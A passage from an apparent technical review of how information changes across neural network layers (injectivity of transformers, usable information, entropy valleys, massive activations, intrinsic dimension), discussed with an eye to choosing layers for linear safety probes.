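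Lorenzen and colleagues recount how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby defended their original findings against Saxe and colleagues on the public review site for the 2018 paper. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that did show the two phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried a kernel density estimator and one based on nearest neighbours, and still found no compression phase. Noshad and colleagues later tested the disputed ReLU example with a new estimator and saw both phases. However, their estimator also sorts nearby activations into shared bins, so clustering could again explain the result.

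The defence was right that a poor estimator can hide a pattern, because fixed bins miss changes in layers with small activations. But the original experiment also used fixed bins, so the same argument weakens it. Shwartz-Ziv (2021) still presents the two phases as a finding in the doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, but acknowledges that information in deterministic networks is hard to measure and that later work on compression and generalisation has had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv leaves open whether those results are due to poor estimators or to theoretical bounds that connect information to generalisation too loosely.

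Shwartz-Ziv avoided the problem by studying infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many of these quantities can be calculated or bounded. The thesis reports that compressing the input helped generalisation in this family. Geiger, reviewing the same line of work, notes that no compression phase appeared and that rising information about the input accompanied overfitting. The two accounts are compatible, because keeping less information may help a network generalise even if it has no separate phase of discarding what it has learned.

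### Rebuilding a layer's input instead

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced mutual information with a quantity that is always finite. A convolutional layer reads its input one small patch at a time. For each layer, they collected 40,000 patches together with the layer's outputs for them, and fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output. The score, on 8,000 further patches, is

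R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average patch. Because the decoder is linear, the score is closer to a measure of usable information than of Shannon information, where usable information is what a restricted classifier can extract.

They applied this to nine well-known image networks. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² started close to 1 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the networks. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

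Depth predicted R² less consistently than width did. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions that account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, then divided by the number of outputs the layer has at each position. Layers with a ratio below 1 had an R² near 1 at any depth, and R² fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Depth predicted R² almost perfectly in VGG16 (−0.97), which repeats one type of layer, but not significantly in ResNet50 (−0.28), which alternates wide and narrow layers. Four ResNet50 layers with identical dimensions had R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. The layer whose input varied along the fewest directions was therefore the easiest to invert.

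To find out how much of this comes from training, they randomized the weights of one layer at a time and fed it the same patches. Averaged over layers, the difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18, and trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of 13 models. These differences are small compared with the drop from 1.0 to 0.4 or below. Much of the decline with depth seems to come from the shape of the layers and the complexity of their input, rather than from filters that have learned to discard that input. Training still has an indirect effect, because the patches come from earlier trained layers.

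R² and mutual information can also rank layers differently. In a Gaussian model of four ResNet18 layers, where both have exact formulas, three layers had trained filters that carried less information than random ones at every noise level. In two of those three, the decoder still achieved a higher R² with the trained filters when the noise was low, because R² gives more weight to the directions in which the input varies most.

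The measure compares a layer's output with that layer's own input, so a low score late in the network does not show how much of the original picture is left. It also leaves out the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input forward unchanged in networks such as ResNet50. A transformer has such connections around every layer, and its residual stream has the same width throughout. The narrow layers that best explain low scores in image networks therefore have no counterpart between one hidden state and the next, and the decline in scores with depth is weak evidence that language models lose information in the same way.

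## Whether language models lose information from layer to layer

Several parts of a transformer discard information when taken alone. For instance, the rescaling before each layer removes almost all trace of a vector's length. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the model as a whole is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same hidden state at the last token. An injective model preserves all information about the prompt, because the hidden state identifies the prompt that produced it.

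### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers transformers in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The weights start at random values drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

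s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where s and s′ are prompts, θ is the trained weights, and r is the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and ask how the squared distance between their states depends on the weights:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes it exactly, so D is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, as x − y is zero only along a line in the plane. D isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch the layers off so that the state is just that token's vector. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy from the first position where they differ.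 Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making D zero, and because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all pairs at once. The conclusion still holds after training, because a gradient step can't map a region of weights with volume onto a set without any.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, all of which use real-analytic activation functions such as GELU and SwiGLU. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to the last token's state at each layer separately, which is the version needed to compare layers. Von Strauss also notes that the proof does not cover ReLU, clipped gradients or low-precision training. On a computer, the weights lie on a finite grid, where the argument about volume no longer applies, so experiments are needed to determine whether real models are injective.

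### Looking for two prompts with the same state

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token states of every pair, roughly 5 billion in all. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found none in any model they tested, at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the end. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code identical except for line breaks at the end.

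They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided.

They also tested whether a model drops text that is irrelevant to its prediction. They placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" every time, yet in Mistral 7B any two final states were at least 3.5 apart.

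Hidden states get longer with depth. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states at each layer, the results stayed roughly level, so the growth in distance with depth may not mean that prompts are easier to tell apart in later layers.

### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and does the same for each later position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, SIPIT needs at most T × V trials, and usually far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Słowikowski and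 Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 prompts of ten tokens and also recovered every one.

SIPIT needs the states at all positions, whereas many safety probes read only the last token. That one state identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering the prompt from it efficiently to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a small transformer that had learned to predict the next token, then trained a decoder to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from the last token's state. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, barely more than the 4.7% it got from an untrained transformer. The same procedure recovered 33.5% from a transformer trained to store its input, so the decoder was not simply too weak. A trained decoder can therefore fail to recover most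 of a passage even from a state that is unique to it.

### Finite precision

Injectivity can't hold for every possible prompt on real hardware, because possible prompts outnumber possible hidden states. At 16 bits per entry, the 4,096 entries of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B hold 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so sequences of 4,000 tokens outnumber the possible states, and some must share one. Almost none of those sequences would ever occur as prompts, which is why the searches could still find no two prompts that share a state.

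Coarser rounding produces collisions among ordinary texts. Von Strauss rounded the stored states of Llama 3.1 8B and found no collisions at 8 bits per entry but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. If m is the smallest distance between two states and d is the number of entries in each state, rounding to steps smaller than m/√d cannot cause a collision. Von Strauss based each layer's step size on its largest entry, so a few extreme values would have made the rounding coarse for all the others. Rounding the weights is less harmful than rounding the states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights.

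The states for different prompts can also become too close to tell apart without any added rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a row of ones, and compared its last-token states for rows that differed by a single digit. Attention takes a weighted average, so each further 1 changes the result less. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. They proved that the states become arbitrarily close as such a row grows, if information about position fades with distance. This is compatible with injectivity, which guarantees that two states differ but not by how much. Repetitive rows are an extreme case, and in a related copying task, adding a comma after every third digit was enough to keep the states apart.

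### The data processing inequality

Let Y be a label, such as whether an answer is a lie, and let Sℓ be the full set of hidden states at layer ℓ, at every position. The model computes each set from the one before it, so the data processing inequality applies to the label as it does to the input:

I(Y; Sℓ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; Sℓ)

If no two prompts produce the same states at a later layer, that layer holds no less information about the label than an earlier one, because its states determine the prompt and the prompt determines the states of every other layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that every hidden state is unique and concluded that the states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, the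 hidden states of a model with fixed weights contain no more Shannon information about whether an answer is a lie than the text does.

A single read position can still gain information through attention. Suppose a prompt ends in a full stop. Before the first layer, the last token's vector represents only the full stop (and in some models its position), so it contains almost no information about whether the prompt is harmful. Each layer can then add information from earlier tokens. In a model with 32 layers, information from the token just before the last can move to the last position at any of the 32 layers. Information from two tokens back has 528 routes, because it can move both positions in one layer or one position in each of two layers. Barbero and colleagues bounded how strongly a token can affect the final state by adding up all such routes, each weighted by the attention along it.

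In the collision search, different prompts already had different last-token states after the first layer. Those states therefore identified the prompt and, in Shannon's sense, contained everything it reveals about the label. Later layers could add no more information about the label at that position, so mutual information cannot explain why a probe does better in the middle of a model than near the start, whether it reads one position or all of them. An estimate with added noise could keep rising after the first layer, but its value would depend on the amount of noise, as it did in the small networks.

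Nikolaou and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account of learning as compression. The result rules out compression in the strict sense of losing information. But the exact information was also constant in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original tanh network, and hidden states can still cluster without ever being identical.

### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of mutual information. This advice doesn't help in choosing a layer, since a perfect probe would do equally well at every layer. They recognised this problem and called for a precise measure of how easy information is to extract.

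Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, each of which turns an input X into probabilities for the label Y. The family must include predictors that ignore X. Then define

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f(Y|X) over all f in V

H_V(Y) = the same, for predictors that ignore X

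I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last line is the usable information, or how much the best allowed predictor gains from seeing X. If V contains every function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes with a sigmoid, it is the improvement in log loss over the best constant guess, which logistic regression is fitted to maximise. For linear predictions of a numerical target, it reduces to the target's variance times R², the score that Spiridonov and colleagues used.

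Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message creates usable information without adding Shannon information.

### A label that is the exclusive-or of two bits

The same thing can happen between two layers. For example, let a and b be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

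| a | b | ab | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A layer whose hidden state is (a, b) determines y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe computes p = σ(w₁a + w₂b + c). When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, p is 0.5 in every row and the log loss is 1 bit, the same as for a blind guess. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is proportional to the sum of p − y over the rows where a = 1, which is (0.5 − 1) + (0.5 − 0) = 0. The slopes for w₂ and c are also zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum, so the usable information is 0 bits.

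Now let the next layer add the product ab to the hidden state. One ReLU unit can compute it, since ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. In every row y = a + b − 2ab, which is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can use

p = σ(k(a + b − 2ab − ½))

The input to σ is k/2 when y = 1 and −k/2 when y = 0. The log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)), or about 0.00007 bits at k = 20, and it approaches zero as k grows. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information has stayed at 1 bit. If a later layer erased ab and kept a and b, the usable information would fall back to 0. A probe's score can therefore rise and then fall with depth even when no layer loses information.

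An answer is false when the model affirms a false claim or denies a true one. Suppose a layer represented whether the claim is true and whether the model affirms it, but not whether the two agree. Across the four possible combinations, a linear probe on that layer would have an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights, although a well-placed threshold could still classify three of the four correctly. Real hidden states are unlikely to be this tidy, and the example doesn't show at what depth a model would compute the comparison.

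Usable information also depends on what one counts as already known. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much information hidden states add to a representation of the word alone. By that measure, properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

For a safety monitor, the family V is the kind of probe the developer intends to deploy, so usable information is the right quantity to compare between layers. Estimating it requires labelled examples and a trained probe at every layer, which amounts to a layer sweep scored by log loss. Usable information therefore explains how a middle layer can be best, but it does not predict which layer that will be.

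## The drop in entropy in the middle layers of language models

Measuring usable information requires labelled examples. A developer without labels would need to identify the layers where probes work using a quantity that depends only on the hidden states. The best-known candidate is matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a set of hidden states spreads over different directions. In many language models, this entropy falls sharply after the early layers and rises again near the final layers, a pattern known as the compression valley.

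### Prompt entropy and dataset entropy

Stack the hidden states from one layer as the rows of a matrix X. Its squared singular values, σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ σᵣ², give the total squared length of the rows along each of r perpendicular directions. Matrix-based entropy treats these as probabilities, after dividing by their sum:

pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

H(X) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Four hidden states of equal length at right angles to one another give four probabilities of ¼, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the third state is instead identical to the first, and the fourth to the second, the entropy is 1 bit. If all four are identical, it is 0.

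The entropy does not change if every hidden state grows by the same factor, whereas an estimate with fixed bins does. But the entropy changes a lot when one hidden state has a much larger norm than the rest.

Skean and colleagues used two versions of this entropy. For prompt entropy, the rows of the matrix are the hidden states of the tokens in a single prompt. For dataset entropy, each row is the average hidden state of one of many prompts. Low entropy means that a few directions dominate, either within one text (prompt entropy) or across texts (dataset entropy). Neither version uses labels or measures mutual information. A layer can have very low entropy and still give every prompt a different hidden state.

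### The valley and the embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues compared several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that process text from left to right. BERT processes text in both directions, and Mamba replaces attention with a running summary that it updates at each token. The researchers took an embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text, from every layer and scored it on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark: 10 on classification, 9 on sentence similarity, 6 on clustering, 4 on reranking search results and 3 on classifying pairs of texts.

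The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. One of the classification tasks, recognising toxic comments, resembles safety monitoring, but most of the others, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, do not.

Prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia. It stayed high throughout BERT, and it varied less across Mamba's layers than across Pythia's. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips.

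Skean and colleagues explained the drop in entropy as an information bottleneck that results from learning to predict the next token. Results from image models partly support this explanation. AIM, which learns to predict the patches of an image in order, had both a drop in entropy and its best accuracy in the middle layers. In four image transformers with other training objectives, accuracy kept improving up to the last layers.

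Mamba is a problem for this explanation, because it also learns by predicting the next token but has no comparable drop in entropy. Skean and colleagues left the underlying cause of the compression to future research.

### Massive activations at the first token

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, attributes the drop in entropy to the first token. In the models they studied, that token's hidden state becomes a massive activation within the first few layers, where its norm grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in some models, and entropy falls at the same layer.

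*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, explains how this happens. In every prompt, attention applies the same linear map to the first token, which turns its hidden state towards a particular direction. An early MLP responds roughly quadratically to this direction and writes enormous values, called massive activations, into a few entries of the residual stream. The following layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those entries, so the massive activations persist until a late layer cancels them by writing their opposites. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also attributes them to the weights of a single layer, and reports that the affected token's properties stay highly consistent across inputs and layers.

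The same token is usually an attention sink, a token that receives heavy attention regardless of its meaning. It passes on almost nothing, so a head with no useful output can attend to it and leave the residual stream nearly unchanged.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured both effects in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The change in the first token's norm from each layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with the change in entropy. This shows that entropy falls where the norm jumps, but not that the values themselves track each other at every depth. Changes in the norm correlated less strongly, at 0.58, with changes in the number of sink heads one layer later.

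### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

A theorem in the same paper shows that the fall in entropy is unavoidable. Let x₀ be the first token's hidden state and xᵢ the others, with θᵢ the angle between x₀ and xᵢ. Define

M = ‖x₀‖²

R = Σ ‖xᵢ‖², summed over the other tokens

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Then

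σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total squared length that the rows have along any single direction. Along the direction of x₀, the first token contributes M and the others contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

All the squared singular values add up to M + R. With c = M/R, the first direction's share of the total is therefore at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

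For a given share, the entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions. This gives an upper bound, for p of at least 1/r:

H(X) ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

As the first token's norm grows, c increases, p approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero. In the smallest Pythia model they studied, with 410 million parameters, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle ones, where it was tight even with α set to zero. The entropy in those middle layers therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of the first token's squared norm to the sum of the other tokens' squared norms.

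### A prompt with 101 tokens

Suppose a prompt has a first token followed by 100 others, and all 101 hidden states are at right angles to one another. The 100 later states have norm 1. Only the first token's norm varies:

| Norm of the first token | Share of the first token's direction | Entropy of all 101 states | Entropy without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.66 bits | 6.64 bits |
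| 10 | 50% | 4.32 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 0.15 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 bits | 6.64 bits |

For example, at norm 100 the first direction has a share of 10,000/(10,000 + 100), or 0.990, and each of the others has about 0.0001. The entropy has fallen almost to zero, even though the other 100 hidden states are the same as in the first row of the table.

A probe that reads the last token computes w·h + b from one of those unchanged states, so its score is identical in all four rows. If the last token's state separates lies from honest answers when the entropy is 6.66 bits, it separates them equally well at 0.002 bits. The drop in entropy is therefore not direct evidence that the last token's state has become simpler or easier to classify.

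How low the entropy falls also depends on the length of the prompt. If a first token of norm 100 is followed by 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the entropy is 1.35 bits instead of 0.15.

Massive activations matter more to a probe that averages over all tokens. In the last row of the table, the first token contributes a vector of length 9.9 to the average, and the other 100 together contribute one of length 0.1. With 200 other tokens, the first token's contribution falls to 5.0. If every prompt starts with the same special marker, this large component depends only on the prompt's length, and a probe could learn to detect length instead of harmfulness if the harmful training prompts were longer. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this. Dataset entropy has the same weakness, because Skean and colleagues computed it from averages over tokens.

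Massive activations can affect a last-token probe too. Sun and colleagues note that full stops and newlines can develop them, and many prompts end in one of these tokens. After the rescaling that precedes each layer, the states of tokens with massive activations are nearly identical, whatever else they contain. A developer can check for this by comparing the norm of the token the probe reads with the norms of ordinary tokens.

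Attention sinks could also affect the last token indirectly. When most heads attend to the first token, they bring in little information from the rest of the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that a measure of how widely heads spread their attention fell from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. This could limit how much new evidence of a lie reaches the last token in the middle layers, but the entropy of the whole prompt does not measure this movement of information between tokens.

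### Removing the massive activation

To test whether the massive activation causes the drop in entropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed that activation from Llama 3 8B. In this model, the first layer's MLP produces it, so they deleted only that MLP's contribution to the first token. Normalised entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The first token's norm remained at most twice that of the other tokens, and the attention sinks disappeared.

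In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages. Deleting one stage made the drop in entropy smaller, and deleting all of them eliminated it. In some models, however, the attention sinks remained after the drop was gone. The evidence that massive activations cause the drop is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause the sinks.

The first-token account also fits two earlier observations. When Skean and colleagues measured entropy inside each layer, they found only mild compression in the outputs of attention and the MLP. The sharp drop appeared once the model added those outputs to the residual stream. They took this as a sign that the residual connections filter out noise. A simpler explanation is that the stream already contains the massive activation, whereas most of the outputs do not. The account also fits Mamba's flatter curve, since a model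 without attention does not need an attention sink, though this is an untested inference.

A more direct test would be to delete the first row of X and recompute the entropy at every layer, but there seem to be no published curves of this kind. The ablation in Llama 3 8B comes closest, but it also changes the computation at later tokens, which can no longer use the first token as a sink. It therefore doesn't show how spread out the later tokens' states are in the unmodified model. Those states could still show a smaller drop in entropy, which would be more relevant to a probe than the drop researchers have measured so far.

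### Three phases and a very wide valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models process text in three phases, which the massive activation separates:

| Relative depth | Phase | Typical attention | First token compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | Mixing | Spread over many tokens | Similar norm |
| 20–85% | Compression | Concentrated on the first token | Norm often over 1,000 times larger |
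| 85–100% | Refinement | On the token itself or its neighbours | Norm less than 10 times larger |

They connect these phases to performance. Linear probes on multiple-choice questions and on the sentiment of film reviews were most accurate in the middle layers. Embeddings were also most accurate there on the same 32 tasks, at between 25% and 75% of depth. Next-token predictions made directly from each layer kept improving up to the last layer. They conclude that compression helps classification, while generating text also needs the final refinement.

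This match is weak evidence because the compression phase covers about two thirds of the network, so a best layer near the middle would fall inside it even if entropy had no effect on probes. The ablations also measured entropy and attention, not probe accuracy. If compression made the middle layers good for probing, removing the massive activation should make probes worse, but no one has tested this.

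The valley can be even wider. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the massive activation appears in layer 2 and disappears in layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, it lasts from layer 7 almost to the end. In Llama 3 8B, only the last layer cancels it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat Llama 3 8B as an extreme outlier in their correlations because the first token's norm is very large at almost every layer. The valley in that model doesn't single out any particular layer, but probe accuracy still peaked in the middle.

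The drop in entropy also stays in the same place when the task changes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the massive activation appears at the same layer of a given model whatever the input, and that the pattern was much the same for mathematics, code and ordinary web text. The best layer for a probe does change, as it did between Wang and colleagues' hallucination datasets, so we cannot predict it from where entropy drops.

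### Models that avoid attention sinks

If the valley were a necessary step in understanding text, models without it should perform worse. Several designs that reduce sinks or massive activations allow at least a rough check of this.

GPT OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, gives each attention head a learned option to attend to no token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations, low entropy and attention sinks in the middle layers, even though the heads should no longer need the first token as a sink. They suggest that the models still use the first token to store a constant bias, because the built-in option cannot store one.

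Gated attention has a much larger effect. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate:

gated output = attention output ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X contains the rescaled hidden states that enter the layer, and W is a learned matrix. When a head's output isn't needed, the gate can now suppress it by bringing σ close to 0. In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Gating the values that tokens pass on, instead of the heads' outputs, reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

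Sun and colleagues separated the two effects further by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The sink ratio here measures how strongly attention heads favour sink tokens:

| Version | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Gated attention | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

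The extra rescaling removed most of the massive activation but kept the sinks. By the theorem, entropy should drop much less in the middle layers of that version, since it depends on the norms and not on where the heads attend. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues measured entropy.

The closest to a direct check is *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026). Su trained models with about 450 million parameters and counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in each layer's hidden states. This count differs from matrix-based entropy, though both fall when a few directions dominate. The count had a clear valley across the layers of the standard model but not the gated one. The gated model also performed slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79 and an average accuracy of 48.8% against 48.1% on six benchmarks. A model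 this small can evidently do without the valley without performing worse. A layer sweep on the gated model would show whether probes still work best in the middle, but Su did not run one.

### Low entropy and poor embeddings

Even the link between low entropy and good embeddings is in dispute. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings reflect meaning or only shared words. Each test had an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor with most of the original's words but a different meaning. For "the dog chased the cat", a paraphrase might be "the cat fled from the dog" and a distractor "the cat chased the dog". A layer passed if its embeddings of the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor.

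In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, embeddings made by averaging over tokens got worse in the middle layers and recovered later. They were weakest at 40% to 60% of depth, where entropy reached its lowest point and began to rise. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity on the standard embedding benchmark also dipped there. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the strongest embeddings appear after entropy has begun to rise, which contradicts the account of Skean and colleagues.

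The two groups used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Low entropy does not fully explain the weak embeddings in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues also tested an embedding model based on Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to every other. Its middle layers had a similar weakness, although its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

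## Intrinsic dimension and word recovery give a different picture of the same layers

Matrix-based entropy describes the overall shape of a set of hidden states, so one very long vector can determine it. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of independent directions needed to describe the states locally, around each state. In several language models, it peaks in the middle layers, where prompt entropy is low.

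### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

Choose one state from the cloud, and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the volume around the state grows with the dth power of the distance. If the states are about equally dense throughout this small region, then

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

On a line, where d = 1, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases. In 10 dimensions this happens once in 1,024 cases. The more dimensions there are, the more similar the two distances become. Given N states, the value of d that makes their ratios most likely is

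d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

If the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, the average logarithm is about 0.05 and d is about 20.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used this two-neighbour method in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. Noise can distort such short distances and make the estimate too high, so Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared the distances to the kth and 2kth neighbours in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They chose a k around which the estimate was stable, often 32.

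Intrinsic dimension and entropy can differ even for simple shapes. Points spaced evenly around a circle spread equally over two directions, so their entropy is 1 bit, but their intrinsic dimension is 1. Points that fill a square centred on the origin also have an entropy of 1 bit, but their intrinsic dimension is 2. Stretching the square to ten times its width lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits and leaves the intrinsic dimension at 2 if the points are dense enough.

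A massive activation has little effect on intrinsic dimension, because one unusual state adds only one ratio to the sum. If the cloud consists of the last tokens of many texts, it doesn't include the first token. The same layers can therefore have very low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension.

### A peak in five language models

Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model has 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 entries. For each estimate, they took the hidden state at the last token of each of 10,000 passages. The passages were 20 tokens long and came from novels, Wikipedia or a mixed collection of text.

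The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most. In four of the five models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, which is roughly 20% to 60% of the way through the network. In OPT, the peak came later, at about layers 17 to 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, but only OLMo's was as high as its first.

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either. The peak therefore depends on what the model has learned and on the text having normal structure.

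They then compared each passage's neighbours across layers. Passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer. But the peak layers of different models grouped the passages in similar ways. This suggests these layers group texts by something more abstract than their wording.

Probing results supported this interpretation. Probes that predicted sentence length began to become less accurate at or shortly before the start of the peak. Probes that detected swapped words, implausible words and reversed clauses reached their best or near-best accuracy within the peak.

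Cheng and colleagues also ran two tests that more closely resemble safety monitoring. They trained linear probes at every layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or harmless. Accuracy on both tasks levelled off within the peak in intrinsic dimension and stayed high in later layers. In OPT, where the peak came later, accuracy also levelled off later. This shared delay is better evidence of a link than if both had occurred at mid-depth in every model, but it comes from only one model.

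Probes seem to start working well at the peak in intrinsic dimension, but that does not seem to be where they work best. Their accuracy does not fall as dimension falls after the peak. A layer before the peak and a layer after it can have the same dimension but very different probe accuracy, so a developer could not rank layers by dimension alone.

### High or low dimension

Valeriani and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, mainly from models of proteins and images. In the protein models, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at 20 to 32 depending on the model's size. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers. They scored each layer by the average fraction of a protein's ten nearest neighbours that shared its evolutionary origin, excluding close relatives. The score was about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers and 0.4 in the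 last layer.

In the larger image models, intrinsic dimension had a local minimum at about 40% of depth, where neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object. Valeriani and colleagues therefore proposed choosing a layer, without using labels, by finding a minimum in intrinsic dimension after the first peak.

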